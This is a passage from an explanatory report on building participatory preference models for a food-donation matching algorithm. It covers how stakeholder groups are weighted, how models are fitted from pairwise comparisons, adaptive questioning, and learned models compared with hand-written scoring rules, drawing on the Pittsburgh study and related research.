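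The average also depends on whose proposals are counted. The 15 people who completed every session were three staff, five people from recipient organisations, five volunteers and two donors. A plain average gives each person an equal say in setting the weights, so donors had little influence over their own low share, although they agreed with it. Respondents can also shift an average by exaggerating. If one of the 15 raises their proposal for their own group from 46% to 100%, that group's average weight rises by 3.6 percentage points. Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for a similar task, setting numerical thresholds for an AI system, because a median limits the effect of extreme or strategic answers. An organisation could take the median proposal for each group and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

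Bachmann and colleagues also argue that the weights should be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. That would take the decision away from the organisation, but somebody must still choose the council. For a food charity, a small meeting with equal numbers from each group, including clients, might be enough. The organisation should publish each group's proposals along with the final weights, so people can see whether a group has voted itself a larger share.

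Participants in Pittsburgh saw the groups' average models before they discussed the weights. This helped them understand what was at stake, but it also allowed them to support the group whose model looked most like their own. Someone who wanted short drives, for example, could see that staff gave travel time a lot of weight. One volunteer was troubled that staff put less weight on need than she did. There is no sign that people tried to manipulate the weights, and most gave reasons based on roles. Still, the study can't show whether people favored staff because they believed staff know best or because they liked the staff's model.

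Participants who propose weights before seeing any models aren't tempted to favour groups whose models agree with their own, but they have to decide without knowing whether the groups disagree at all. It is better to ask them twice. They first propose weights and record their reasons, then see the models and may revise their proposals. If a group's share changes sharply at the second stage, the organisation can ask why. Participants might have good reason to lower a group's weight if its models show little care or leave out a concern everyone else shares, but they should not raise it because the group's model agrees with theirs.

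### Small groups and a rerun of past cases

Dividing a group's votes among a few people makes each of them powerful. If one of the three staff members left and withdrew their model, the other two would have 23 votes each. If one of the eight recipient organisations left, each of the others would have 3.4 votes instead of 3.0.

The groups also differ in whom their models can represent. The three staff members were everyone who oversaw matching, so there is no wider group to estimate, although new staff may think differently. The six volunteers represented a much larger number of drivers. If four of the six favour small charities, the share of all volunteers who agree could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96% (a standard 95% interval). Even that range assumes the six were chosen at random, and they were not. Giving volunteers more votes would not fix this, because it would only give more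 weight to the same six people's views.

An organisation can find out how much all this matters by rerunning past cases. It keeps every personal model fixed, changes only the weights, and compares the recommendations. Lee and colleagues had the necessary records, but their published results on past donations use only the weights that participants chose. Four versions would cover most of the disagreement described above:

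| Version | Staff | Recipients | Volunteers | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen by participants | 46% | 24% | 19% | 11% |
| Every model equal | 13% | 35% | 26% | 26% |
| Every group equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| No staff models | 0% | 44% | 35% | 20% |

For each past donation, the organisation should record whether the top charity changes and how many of the twelve charities shown to the dispatcher change. It should also compare driving times and the amount of food going to poorer neighbourhoods under each version over several months, since small differences in single decisions can add up. The weights may matter less than the people arguing about them expect, because in Pittsburgh every group's average model had distance among its three most important factors and favoured needier recipients. But staff gave travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than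 other factors, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly, so a smaller share for staff could well redirect some food.

A further run removes each model in turn and gives its votes to the rest of its group, which shows whether many decisions depend on one person's model. Another adds an invented client model based only on need and gives it the same share of the votes as the recipients. This can't replace asking clients, but if it changes many recommendations, leaving clients out is affecting where the food goes, and the organisation should recruit some before it uses the system.

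Before anyone sees the results, the organisation should agree on which versions of the weights to test and how much the results would have to change to reopen the discussion. Otherwise each group can wait for the results and then defend whichever weights suit it.

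## Collecting comparisons and fitting a model for each person

Once the panel and the list of factors are set, each participant compares pairs of charities, and a program turns their answers into weights for the factors. A single answer shows which charity the person picked, but not how strongly they preferred it or which factor decided the choice. The program has to infer both from dozens of answers, which requires an assumption about how people make mistakes when they choose.

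### From utilities to the chance of a choice

The Pittsburgh researchers treated each answer as a noisy reading of a weighted sum. They used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, as Noothigattu and colleagues had in their self-driving car study. The model adds a random error to each option's true utility, drawn from a bell curve that is equally wide for every option.

Suppose a participant's weights are −0.8 for travel and 1.2 for poverty. As before, 60 minutes of driving and a 60% poverty rate each count as 1. Option A is 15 minutes away in a neighbourhood with 30% poverty, so its factors are (0.25, 0.5). Option B is 30 minutes away in a neighbourhood with 54% poverty, so its factors are (0.5, 0.9).

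- utility(A) = (−0.8 × 0.25) + (1.2 × 0.5) = 0.40
- utility(B) = (−0.8 × 0.5) + (1.2 × 0.9) = 0.68

B is better by 0.28, so the participant picks B unless the two errors happen to favour A by more than that. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with variance 2σ². The chance of choosing B is therefore

P(B over A) = Φ[(utility(B) − utility(A)) ÷ (σ√2)]

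where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With σ = 1, the number in the square brackets is 0.28 ÷ 1.41 = 0.198, and Φ(0.198) is about 0.58. This participant would choose B about 58% of the time.

The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off the charity needed. Here 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5, so each extra percentage point of poverty justifies another minute and a half of driving. The poverty rate in B's neighbourhood is 24 points higher, which justifies 36 extra minutes, and the drive is only 15 minutes longer.

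The overall size of the weights indicates how consistently a person answers, not how much they care. Doubling both weights leaves every ranking unchanged but raises the chance of choosing B to 65%. The size also depends on the error variance the model assumes, because choices alone can't fix the scale of utility. Noothigattu and colleagues give each option's error a variance of ½ instead of 1. With the weights above, before doubling, B's chance would then be 61%, and weights fitted to the same answers come out smaller by a factor of 1.41. Averaging several people's weights requires putting them on a common scale first, as Lee and colleagues did when they built an average model for each stakeholder group.

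If two charities are identical except that one is a minute further away, the model puts the chance of choosing the nearer one at only 50.4%, because it gives every option the same error. Almost anybody would choose the nearer one every time, since the other has no advantage. Random questions rarely produce such a pair, so this flaw probably did little harm in Pittsburgh. It does suggest that people's mistakes come partly from another source, such as weighing driving a little differently from one question to the next.

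### How an answer changes the weights

The fitting program starts from a guess, often with every weight at zero. It calculates how likely the participant's actual answers would be under those weights, changes the weights slightly in the direction that makes the answers more likely, and repeats until no small change helps. Lee and colleagues did this with gradient descent, a standard method for such problems. In symbols, the program looks for the weights that maximise

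log Φ(*z*₁) + log Φ(*z*₂) + … + log Φ(*zₙ*)

where *z* for each answer is the utility of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one, divided by √2. A single answer contributes this much to each step:

change in weights = step size × [φ(*z*) ÷ (√2 × Φ(*z*))] × (chosen factors − rejected factors)

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. The part in square brackets is large when the answer was unlikely under the current weights, and close to zero when it was very likely.

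Comparing the question above with an easier one shows the effect. In the easier question, option C is 6 minutes away with 54% poverty, and option D is an hour away with 6% poverty. C is better on both counts, and the current weights give it an 88% chance of being chosen. The table shows how one answer to each question would change the weights from −0.8 and 1.2, with a step size of 0.1.

| Answer | Predicted chance | Travel weight afterwards | Poverty weight afterwards |
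|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 58% | −0.788 | 1.219 |
| A over B | 42% | −0.816 | 1.174 |
| C over D | 88% | −0.814 | 1.213 |
| D over C | 12% | −0.693 | 1.105 |

Choosing A over B is mildly surprising, and it makes driving count for slightly more and poverty for slightly less. Choosing D over C moves the weights 7.5 times as far as the expected answer, C, would have, and moves both towards zero. The ratio between them hardly changes, from 1.50 to 1.59, so the program treats this answer mainly as evidence that the participant is inconsistent. The participant may have misread the screen or had a reason that neither factor captures, but the program can't distinguish the two. In a full fit, the other forty or so answers would largely correct for it.

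Perfectly consistent answers also cause a problem. If some set of weights reproduces every answer, doubling those weights makes the answers more likely, so the program would keep enlarging them forever. Programmers therefore stop it early or add a penalty for large weights. The ranking of the charities depends only on the ratios between the weights, so their final size doesn't affect the Borda count.

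### The Pittsburgh questions and the models tried on them

In the first session, a web application randomly generated pairs of imaginary charities. It used realistic ranges for each factor and left out improbable combinations, such as a very rich neighbourhood with very high poverty. Participants talked through their reasoning as they answered 40 to 50 questions. Those who later updated their models used the same application.

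Lee and colleagues then tried several kinds of model. For each kind, they set aside 14% of the answers, fitted the model to the rest, and measured its held-out accuracy, which is the share of the set-aside answers it predicted correctly. For someone who gave 45 answers, the test covers about six, so one lucky guess raises the accuracy by 17 percentage points. The models can therefore be compared only by their average accuracy over the whole panel, and Lee and colleagues rank these averages without giving figures.

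| Model | How it differs from the model they chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | Errors follow a lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, instead of a bell curve | Less accurate overall |
| Squared terms | Each factor also enters squared, so utility can rise and then fall | Slightly less accurate |
| Terms up to degree 4 | Factors can also multiply each other, as in travel × poverty | Less accurate with each added degree |
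| Ranking SVM | Looks for the widest gap between chosen and rejected options, with no model of error | Less accurate |
| Decision tree | Applies a series of yes-or-no rules to the differences between the two options | Less accurate, and overfitted badly |
| Neural network | Has a single layer and works on the differences between the two options | Slightly better than the similar Plackett-Luce model |

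The neural network's result is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues say that it slightly outperformed the linear model it resembles, but also that models of utility strongly outperformed every approach that worked directly on pairs, including the network. The network has one layer and no curved response, so it is a weighted sum. The ranking SVM in its usual form is also a weighted sum, so too much flexibility can't explain why it did worse. The study therefore provides evidence against curved terms and trees on small samples, but doesn't test larger neural networks.

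The number of weights explains the result for the curved terms. Seven of the eight factors differ between charities, so the plain model has seven weights to estimate. Adding squares makes 14. Including every product of factors makes 35 weights at degree 2, 119 at degree 3 and 329 at degree 4. After the researchers set aside the test answers, a participant who gave 45 answers had about 39 left. A formula with 329 weights can reproduce almost any pattern of 39 answers, even random ones. Many very different formulas then fit equally well, and there is no way to tell from the data which of them will predict the next answer correctly. Decision trees have the same problem, because each rule splits the answers into smaller groups until a group contains only one or two. Lee and colleagues limited the depth of the trees and pruned them for this reason.

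More flexibility did help in one case, the models for participants who considered donation type. Separate formulas for common and uncommon food made the predictions more accurate overall, even though each formula had only about half the data. Unlike the general curves, the split matched a distinction these participants made.

### What a straight line misses

Many participants preferred mid-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a weighted sum can't express. Suppose someone always chooses a pantry with 500 clients a month over one with 100 or one with 900, and is indifferent between the last two. The fitting program raises the weight on size each time they choose the middle pantry over the small one, and lowers it by the same amount each time they choose it over the large one. The weight ends up near zero, so the model treats all three pantries as equally suitable.

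The error is worse when the questions are unbalanced. If the person mostly sees small and medium pantries, the weight on size will be positive and the model will rank the largest pantry in the city first, the opposite of what they want. In Pittsburgh, some people rejected their fitted models because the models had learned rules they disagreed with. Lee and colleagues give the example of a weight that keeps rising with size.

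A squared term fixes this. With size scaled so that 1,000 clients count as 1, the formula 4 × size − 4 × size² peaks at 500 clients. Lee and colleagues found that adding a squared term for every factor captured the shape of people's preferences better but made predictions slightly worse. Participants were already thinking aloud, so a researcher who hears someone favour medium-sized organisations could instead add a squared term for size alone and estimate eight weights instead of 14. The researcher should still test whether this improves predictions, since people's choices don't always match what they say.

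Moral judgments may depart from a weighted sum in other ways. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan's 1988 objection that the importance of one factor can depend on the others. For example, someone might think that a neighbourhood's poverty matters a great deal when a pantry has had no food for two months but hardly at all when it had a delivery yesterday. The paper also cites a 2016 study by Cohen and Ahn that fitted many kinds of formula to people's answers to moral dilemmas and often found that exponential functions fit best.

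Designers have to make some assumption about the formula, and with 45 answers it has to be a strong one. Zilberstein and colleagues consider two people about whom a designer knows only that neither ever likes an option less when one of its factors improves. Finding the option with the highest total utility for the two can require information that grows exponentially with the number of factors. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that a weighted sum is the right assumption.

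### Predicting answers and recovering weights

A model can predict a person's answers well and still have the wrong weights. Suppose every question compares a charity five minutes away with one an hour away, with little difference in poverty, and the participant always picks the closer one. Almost any weights that penalize longer drives will reproduce these answers and correctly predict answers to similar questions. But they may fail when a real donation requires a choice between a charity 10 minutes away and one 15 minutes away in a much poorer area.

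*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves a general version of this. When every answer is correct, a moderate number of random questions is enough to predict answers to more questions of the same kind. For many ways of drawing the questions, however, no reasonable number is enough to recover the weights themselves. Errors can make even prediction hard, although the proof relies on an extreme case in which the same nearly tied pair comes up every time, so each answer is close to a coin toss. Prediction is feasible if the questions vary enough and near-ties are not too common.

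These results are less discouraging for Pittsburgh than they seem. The web application varied all the factors, and Ge and colleagues cite an earlier result that random questions reveal the weights if the questions vary in every direction and people's errors follow a logistic distribution, which is close in shape to the bell curve. The errors even help, because how often a person contradicts themselves on a type of question shows how nearly equal they find the two options.

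How much this matters depends on what the organisation does with the model. The Borda count uses only rankings, so moderately wrong weights may do no harm. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights of their heart transplant volunteers, and the Pittsburgh participants saw graphs of their own weights and had to judge whether the weights were right. Both uses require the weights themselves to be accurate.

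### Choosing each question from the earlier answers

Ge and colleagues also prove that a program can recover the weights efficiently if it can choose the questions, even if some answers contain errors. The usual approach is to track every set of weights that agrees with the answers so far and ask the question that will rule out the most of them.

Suppose there are only two factors, shorter drives and greater poverty, which both count in a charity's favour and have weights that add up to 1. The program then has to estimate only the weight on driving. For the participant from the example, whose weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 1.2, that weight is 0.4. At the start, the program can only place it between 0 and 1.

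1. It offers a charity that is 15 minutes closer against one that is 15 percentage points poorer. A person with a driving weight of 0.5 would be indifferent. The participant picks the poorer one, so the weight is below 0.5.
2. Next it offers one that is 36 minutes closer against one that is 12 points poorer, where the break-even weight is 0.25. The participant picks the closer one, so the weight is between 0.25 and 0.5.
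3. Then it offers 30 minutes against 18 points, which break even at 0.375. The participant again picks the closer one, leaving a range of 0.375 to 0.5.

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Ten random questions with break-even points spread evenly between 0 and 1 would leave a range about 0.18 wide on average. Most of the later questions would add no information, because the earlier answers already imply what the participant will say.

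With more factors, the range becomes a solid shape with one dimension for each independent weight, and each answer removes part of it. Finding the question that cuts the shape exactly in half is difficult, so programs approximate. Zilberstein and colleagues cut through a central point that is easy to compute, then finish with a slower procedure that guarantees a given accuracy.

Zilberstein and colleagues show that learning *d* weights to within an error of ε takes at least on the order of *d* × log(1/ε) questions, however the questions are chosen. This is because there are roughly (1/ε)^(*d*−1) sets of weights that differ by more than the permitted error, and *k* either-or answers can distinguish at most 2^*k* of them. For the seven factors in Pittsburgh and an error of 0.05, the minimum is about 26 questions, ignoring constants, and each halving of the error adds about six. The 40 to 50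 questions in the first session were not far above this minimum, which assumes ideal questions and no mistakes.

In simulations with six factors and error-free answers, Zilberstein and colleagues found that their cutting method needed up to about 50 questions to reach its accuracy targets, while random questions did not reach them within 250. Those targets were for the accuracy of the weights, but rough weights are enough to predict most random pairs, since most of those aren't close. For the Pittsburgh participants who left early, the fitted models predicted 82% of held-out answers on average, and most of those models were fitted only to answers from the first session's random questions.

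### When people give inconsistent answers

Halving the range is efficient because it never revisits values it has ruled out, but this also makes it vulnerable to wrong answers. If the participant in the example answers the first question wrongly, the program rules out every driving weight below 0.5, including the true value of 0.4. Even if every later answer is correct, the search closes in on 0.5. When Zilberstein and colleagues added errors to their simulated answers, an algorithm by Ge and colleagues that needs close to the minimum number of questions lost the most accuracy. The method by Zilberstein and colleagues needed about as many questions and ended up with 30% less error.

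One remedy is to rule weights out less strictly. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tests a method that keeps any weights whose total contradiction with the answers stays within a set limit. The limit grows with the square root of the number of questions, from 0.18 units of utility after one question to 0.57 after ten. Unlike the guessing game, the method asks the question that will lead to the best final recommendation in the worst case, so it doesn't use questions to narrow down weights when doing so would not change the recommendation.

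Johnston and colleagues tried this on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and compared policies for giving critical care beds to Covid patients. Each of the 25 policies was described by 16 figures, such as life-years saved and survival rates by age, which the researchers had simulated from British data. Everyone answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, in either order, with three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. The program then used each set of answers to recommend a policy, and the participant chose between the two recommendations without knowing which set of answers each came from.

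After the researchers removed careless responses, 193 people were left, and 155 of them preferred one recommendation to the other. Of these, 94 chose the policy found with adaptive questions and 61 chose the one found with random questions, a difference that chance would produce about one time in a hundred. This is good evidence from real people, and since the program made both recommendations in the same way, the questions must account for the gap. The advantage is still modest, and the conditions suited the adaptive method well, because ten questions are very few for 16 figures and the task was to pick one policy from a short list. The participants were not stakeholders of any hospital, and no hospital used the results.

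Keswani and colleagues examined less favourable conditions with simulated people. They gave each one random weights on 3 to 15 factors, asked between 5 and 50 questions, and tested the fitted model on 1,000 new comparisons. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One selects the question closest to a toss-up under the current estimated weights. The other is a Bayesian method that keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and selects the question expected to be most informative about them.

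The outcome depended on why the simulated people were inconsistent. If they had fixed weights and made errors in applying them, as the Thurstone-Mosteller model assumes, the Bayesian method did better than random questions even when the errors were large. If their weights shifted from one question to the next, adaptive and random questions did about equally well at almost every level of noise. The example of the two nearly identical charities suggests that real people's weights shift somewhat, so the Bayesian method's advantage in practice is probably smaller than the Thurstone-Mosteller model implies.

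Changes of mind were more damaging. When simulated people switched to entirely new weights partway through, the Bayesian method recovered within 20 questions if there were five factors. With ten factors, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions after the switch, and sometimes worse, because they kept choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied. Pittsburgh's seven factors fall between these cases. Some participants there felt they had applied their rules inconsistently, particularly in the first few questions, which an adaptive program relies on most.

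The adaptive methods also lost most of their advantage when the simulated people did not use a weighted sum of the listed factors. They still had an advantage with a few interactions between factors, but it shrank as the number of interactions or missing factors grew. When the simulated people followed simple if-then rules, adaptive questions were no better than random ones with few factors and only marginally better with many.

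Random questions have other advantages that simulations of accuracy don't measure. Because the Pittsburgh answers came from random questions, the researchers could fit seven kinds of model to them and compare the results fairly. Questions picked to suit a weighted sum would have been less useful for fitting trees or squared terms. Adaptive questions also make a poor test because nearly all of them are close calls, so a model will get more of them wrong than it would with ordinary donations. They are also harder for participants, who face one difficult dilemma after another.

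For a panel like Pittsburgh's, a mixture of random and adaptively chosen questions seems best. An hour-long session could begin with about ten random questions for practice, which the program ignores when it fits the weights. It could continue with 20 or 25 chosen by a Bayesian method that allows for errors, and end with ten more random ones kept back for testing. If most participants say that they changed their minds along the way, the organisation should use random questions throughout and ask a larger number. A project with earlier participants could instead follow Keswani and colleagues' suggestion and reuse a fixed list of the questions that revealed most about those people. A fixed list needs no calculation between questions, and a mistaken answer can't affect which questions come next.

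## Choosing between pairwise comparisons and explicit rules

To find out how many minutes of driving someone thinks it is worth to reach a poorer neighbourhood, researchers can fit weights to the person's answers to dozens of pairwise comparisons or, more directly, have the person write the formula. Lee and colleagues had participants in Pittsburgh do both, then asked each of them which version the program should use.

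### Writing a rule in points

A person builds an explicit-rule model by deciding how many points an option earns on each factor, and the option with the most points ranks first. The Pittsburgh participants could use any scale, though the researchers' examples ran from 0 to 30. The researchers also tried hand-drawn decision trees, but these soon became too complicated to use.

Participants often wrote rules that go up in steps. An invented rule of this kind might award:

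- 20 points for a drive of up to 20 minutes, 10 for up to 40 minutes and none beyond that
- no points for a poverty rate below 20%, 15 for a rate of 20% to 40% and 30 for anything higher
- 10 points for an organisation with 200 to 600 clients a month

The last line expresses a preference for mid-sized organisations, which a weighted sum can't do. But steps are crude. Suppose the three charities from the first example are all mid-sized. Charity *a* gets 30 points, while *b* and *c* each get 35, although *c* is 12 minutes further away than *b* and somewhat poorer. A charity 21 minutes away also gets ten fewer points than one 20 minutes away.

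Each participant tried their rule on three to five comparisons and changed the points if they disliked the result. The session took about an hour, and two people came back for another half-hour of changes. Testing a rule on so few comparisons is a weak check. In the later test, participants' rules matched 78% of their choices on average, and a rule that accurate would match all the choices in a four-comparison check 37% of the time.

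### The test on 50 new comparisons

Thirteen participants used pairwise comparisons to retrain their learned models. Before the next session, the researchers also gave all participants the same 50 new comparisons and did not use the answers to fit the models.

In that session, a researcher labelled the two models "Model X" and "Model Y", drew them as graphs on the same scale, and described both as the participant's own. The researcher then went through every comparison on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, working out the scores on paper. Participants learned which model was which only after choosing one. Hiding the methods' names stops people from favouring a method by name, although anyone who remembered writing a rule in steps could probably recognise it on a graph.

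Fifteen people chose between the two methods, and 14 of them had answered the 50 comparisons. The averages here come from the individual scores that Lee and colleagues published.

| | Learned model | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 83% | 78% |
| Lowest accuracy | 56% | 68% |
| Highest accuracy | 94% | 92% |
| More accurate for | 10 people | 3 people |
| Chosen by | 10 people | 5 people |

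The two models tied for one person. The three people whose written rules did better were all volunteers, and for two of them the gap was wide. Their written rules were right 80% and 88% of the time, compared with 56% and 68% for their learned models. The learned models were more accurate on average, but they also had the worst failures, since 56% is barely better than a coin toss.

Many of the participants who chose the learned model had built it last and felt that it reflected their current thinking. Others liked its finer gradations, or preferred its linear scoring to the stepped scores in their own rules. Four of the five who chose the written rule thought it was better at weighing the factors that mattered to them and ignoring those that didn't.

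These results weakly favour the learned models. The average gap is about 5 percentage points, but with 14 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in favour of written rules to 13 points in favour of learned models. If people had no preference, a vote at least as lopsided as 10 to 5 would happen about 30% of the time.

The order of the sessions also helped the learned models. One volunteer's first comparisons sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing a rule, this volunteer decided that size should not matter, and then answered the second round of comparisons accordingly. The retrained model therefore benefited from the rule-writing, but the study did not have participants revise their rules after the second round.

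Another problem is that the test used the same format as the training. If comparisons make people think more about driving, for example, that will affect both the training and test answers, and the learned model will score higher for reproducing the effect. The written rule scores lower whenever its author's answer departs from it, even if the author would later call that answer a mistake.

### Two people whose answers conflicted

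One participant, R2, directed a centre with a shelter and a food pantry. His learned model matched 45 of his 50 answers and his written rule matched only 38, but he chose the rule, even after the researcher had shown him all 12 of the rule's mismatches. He trusted the thinking behind the rule and did not trust his own answers to the comparisons. He believed that policy should follow from defined principles rather than from case-by-case decisions. If he is right, the 12 mismatches are his own mistakes, and reproducing them makes a model worse.

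F3, a staff member who helps decide where food goes, had the opposite reaction. The comparisons reminded her of daily operations, and her answers favoured short drives, while the rule she wrote favoured equity factors such as income and poverty. She liked using the rule to push herself beyond operational thinking, but chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Her two models scored 92% and 86%, so models with different priorities can predict nearly the same share of answers.

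Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how assigning points makes people think about what should count in general, whereas a comparison brings particular places to mind. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations. One pantry employee said that writing the rule was easier because it took the emotion out, while a volunteer called the process "robotic". The researchers suggest that participants may have expressed idealistic beliefs when writing rules, and more realistic ones that allowed for emotions and practical limits when making comparisons. They also cite earlier moral psychology experiments in which the vividness of a scenario affected people's answers.

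This is plausible, but it rests on what a few people said in interviews, and the study did not vary the order of the two methods. Part of F3's conflict may have a simpler explanation. Someone who gives poverty up to 30 points and driving up to 20 may not have worked out how many minutes of driving they are trading for poverty. If both scales are linear from 0 to 60, each percentage point of poverty justifies a minute and a half of driving. F3 might have found her own trade-off excessive if she had seen it in minutes. An organisation can check this by converting the points into minutes and asking whether the person agrees. If the conflict remains, abstraction becomes a more convincing explanation.

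### Later comparisons of the formats

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) later compared formats with more people, though on a different task. The researchers asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person spent 15 minutes on each of three methods, in random order: labelling examples, writing keyword rules, and describing the unwanted comments in plain language to a language model. The researchers tested the filters on 100 saved comments that the person had already labelled.

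The plain-language descriptions generally produced better filters more quickly. This slightly weakens the objection about test format, since the test consisted of labelled examples and labelling still did not do best. Participants found labelling easiest when they had a strong feeling they couldn't define, rules easiest when they wanted to block a specific topic, and descriptions easiest when a preference was clear and general. With all three methods, filters were hard to improve after the first attempt. People who wrote descriptions often resorted to pasting in examples the filter had got wrong, or to writing descriptions that looked like rules.

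Filtering comments is very different from deciding who gets food, and keyword rules don't weigh one factor against another. Still, the results are consistent with those in Pittsburgh, where comparisons helped people work out their views and written rules helped them settle on those views.

In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues interviewed 25 shift workers as they used a scheduling tool that collected their preferences through rankings and pairwise comparisons. The study compares these two ways of asking for preferences, but does not show how well either would do against a rule the workers wrote themselves.

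### Which answer should count

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) argues for judging pairs of people rather than stating rules. It likens this to moral perception, the philosophical theory that we recognise what is fair by seeing it, not by applying rules. It adds that machine learning succeeds because simple written rules can't capture complex decisions. The first argument is a good reason to show cases to anybody who writes a rule. The second does not transfer well to Pittsburgh, where the learned model is itself a simple formula, often simpler than the steps people wrote by hand. The Pittsburgh model also can't be checked against an outside fact, as a model that predicts loan repayment can.

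The choice of format for a staff member affects more than that person's model, because staff models carry the most votes. The charity wanted a program partly to correct decisions made for convenience. If comparisons bring out a dispatcher's habits, the program may preserve some of those decisions. But dispatchers also have a practical reason to consider travel time, since food won't be delivered if no volunteer is willing to make the drive.

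It would help to ask F3 why travel time matters to her. If she values volunteers' time highly in itself, travel time belongs in her model. But she may expect volunteers to refuse long trips, which is a prediction about other people, and the Pittsburgh staff had overestimated how much their volunteers minded driving. The organisation could deal with possible refusals by limiting driving time or leaving them to the dispatcher, and let F3's vote express how much she thinks need should count.

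If the two models still conflict after such questions, the person should choose between them after seeing the cases on which the models disagree. R2 and F3 had both seen those cases, and they chose differently for sensible reasons. An organisation that imposed one format on everybody would have overruled one of them. Someone who can't decide could let each model cast half of their votes.

### Aims that neither format captures

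Some aims concern the whole pattern of decisions and don't appear in any single case. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show how pairwise comparisons can fail to capture these aims. In an example adapted from theirs, there are two deliveries a week to allocate between two equally needy pantries, North and South. A participant mostly wants each pantry to get one delivery, but slightly prefers North.

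A participant may want two deliveries split evenly between two pantries, North and South, but slightly prefer North. When asked only which pantry should get Monday's delivery, the participant can't decide based on the wish for an even split, because choosing North gives an even split if South gets the other delivery, and choosing South does if North gets it. These two possibilities cancel out, so the participant picks North because of the slight preference. The same happens with the other delivery, so the learned model sends both to North.

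Suppose this person gives 90% of the weight to an even split and 10% to the preference for North. One delivery each then scores 0.95 out of 1, because it fully achieves the even split and half satisfies the preference for North. The learned rule scores 0.10, barely better than sending everything to South, which scores 0. Flanigan and Si prove that researchers cannot learn the weight of an aim like the even split from comparisons alone, whatever method they use to fit the model.

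In Pittsburgh, participants who want food spread evenly can partly express this by picking the charity that has waited longer, because two of the factors record how recently and how often each charity has received food. But a participant who wants every district to get a fair share of the year's food can't express that, because the comparisons don't show where each charity is. A written scoring rule has the same limitation, since it also scores one charity at a time, so people have to state such aims in words.

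Comparisons that force a choice can also hide indecision. Flanigan and Si reread transcripts of 20 interviews about kidney allocation and found that 18 contained signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. The interviews come from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). The researchers who ran that study expected all three of their comparisons to be difficult, so ordinary questions would probably produce less hesitation.

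To see how much forced answers matter, Flanigan and Si simulated people who settled hard cases by either tossing a coin, following their most important factor, or favouring the recipient most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions lost at most 2.6% of the available utility on average, but the loss in the worst single decision ranged from 17% to 39%.

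Learning was faster when the simulated people could report that they couldn't decide. In one setting with moderate indecision, about 25 questions reduced the error in the weights to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulation assumed that people resolved every hard case without bias. Real people might use a "can't decide" button to avoid thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge, so the gain in practice is uncertain.

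### Using both methods in turn

The Pittsburgh sequence (comparisons, then a rule, then more comparisons) is a good basis for other projects. The version below keeps that order and adds steps to address the weaknesses described above.

1. **Start with words.** Ask what should count, what should not, and what the program should achieve over a year. The kidney interviews began with an open question of this kind, followed by a list of further factors, one at a time. The first comparison then set two factors that the person had called relevant against each other, with everything else equal. An aim that concerns the whole pattern may need a new factor, or a limit built into the program.
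2. **Ask 40 to 50 comparisons,** with a "can't decide" button. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people why they answered as they did, because their explanations can bring up aims they had not mentioned.
3. **Have the person write a rule** before they see the fitted weights, and translate the points into minutes of driving. Try it on about 15 cases, including some on which it disagrees with the learned model. A rule that matches 78% of its author's choices would get through 15 random cases without a mismatch only about 2% of the time.
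4. **Ask new comparisons and refit the model,** then let the person revise the rule as well, so that both models reflect their latest thinking. Half the panel should write the rule before answering any comparisons. If that half ends up with noticeably different priorities, the order may be influencing people.
5. **Show both models without labels.** Test them on new comparisons and also on a task that neither model comes from, such as picking from a list of twelve charities for a past donation, as a dispatcher would.
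6. **Let the person choose,** record the reason, and allow changes to the chosen model.

Either method can fail for a particular person, and the organisation should watch for this during the sessions.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The learned model predicts little more than half of new answers | The person answers inconsistently, or cares about something the formula can't express | Have them write a rule and see whether it predicts better |
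| The graph of the learned model shows a preference the person rejects, such as ever more points for size | A straight line doesn't fit their view, or there were too few answers | Let them set that factor by hand |
| The person keeps asking where the other deliveries went | They have an aim for the whole pattern | Add a factor or a limit |
| The person changes the points after every test case and never settles | They have no general view yet | Return to comparisons |
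| Very different charities tie, or nearly identical ones get very different scores | The steps are too coarse | Use narrower steps or a sloping line |
| The trade-off in minutes surprises the person | They assigned points without considering the amounts at stake | Reset the points, starting from the trade-off |

The first sign is worth acting on because Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models tended to be inaccurate when participants said they were applying their rules inconsistently. For the volunteer whose learned model was right only 56% of the time, the written rule was right 80% of the time.

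If there is only time for one session, pairwise comparisons are the safer choice, because participants don't need to have formed a general view beforehand, and the method still produced usable models for people who left the Pittsburgh study early. The last ten minutes should be spent showing the participant a graph of the resulting model and correcting any factor that looks wrong to them.

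## Checking that a model speaks for its person

A personal model will vote on hundreds of cases that its person never sees, so the organisation needs evidence that the two would usually agree. The standard evidence is held-out accuracy. A high score shows that the fitted pattern carries over to new questions of the same kind, but not why the person chose as they did or whether the remaining errors have anything in common.

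### What 80% accuracy can hide

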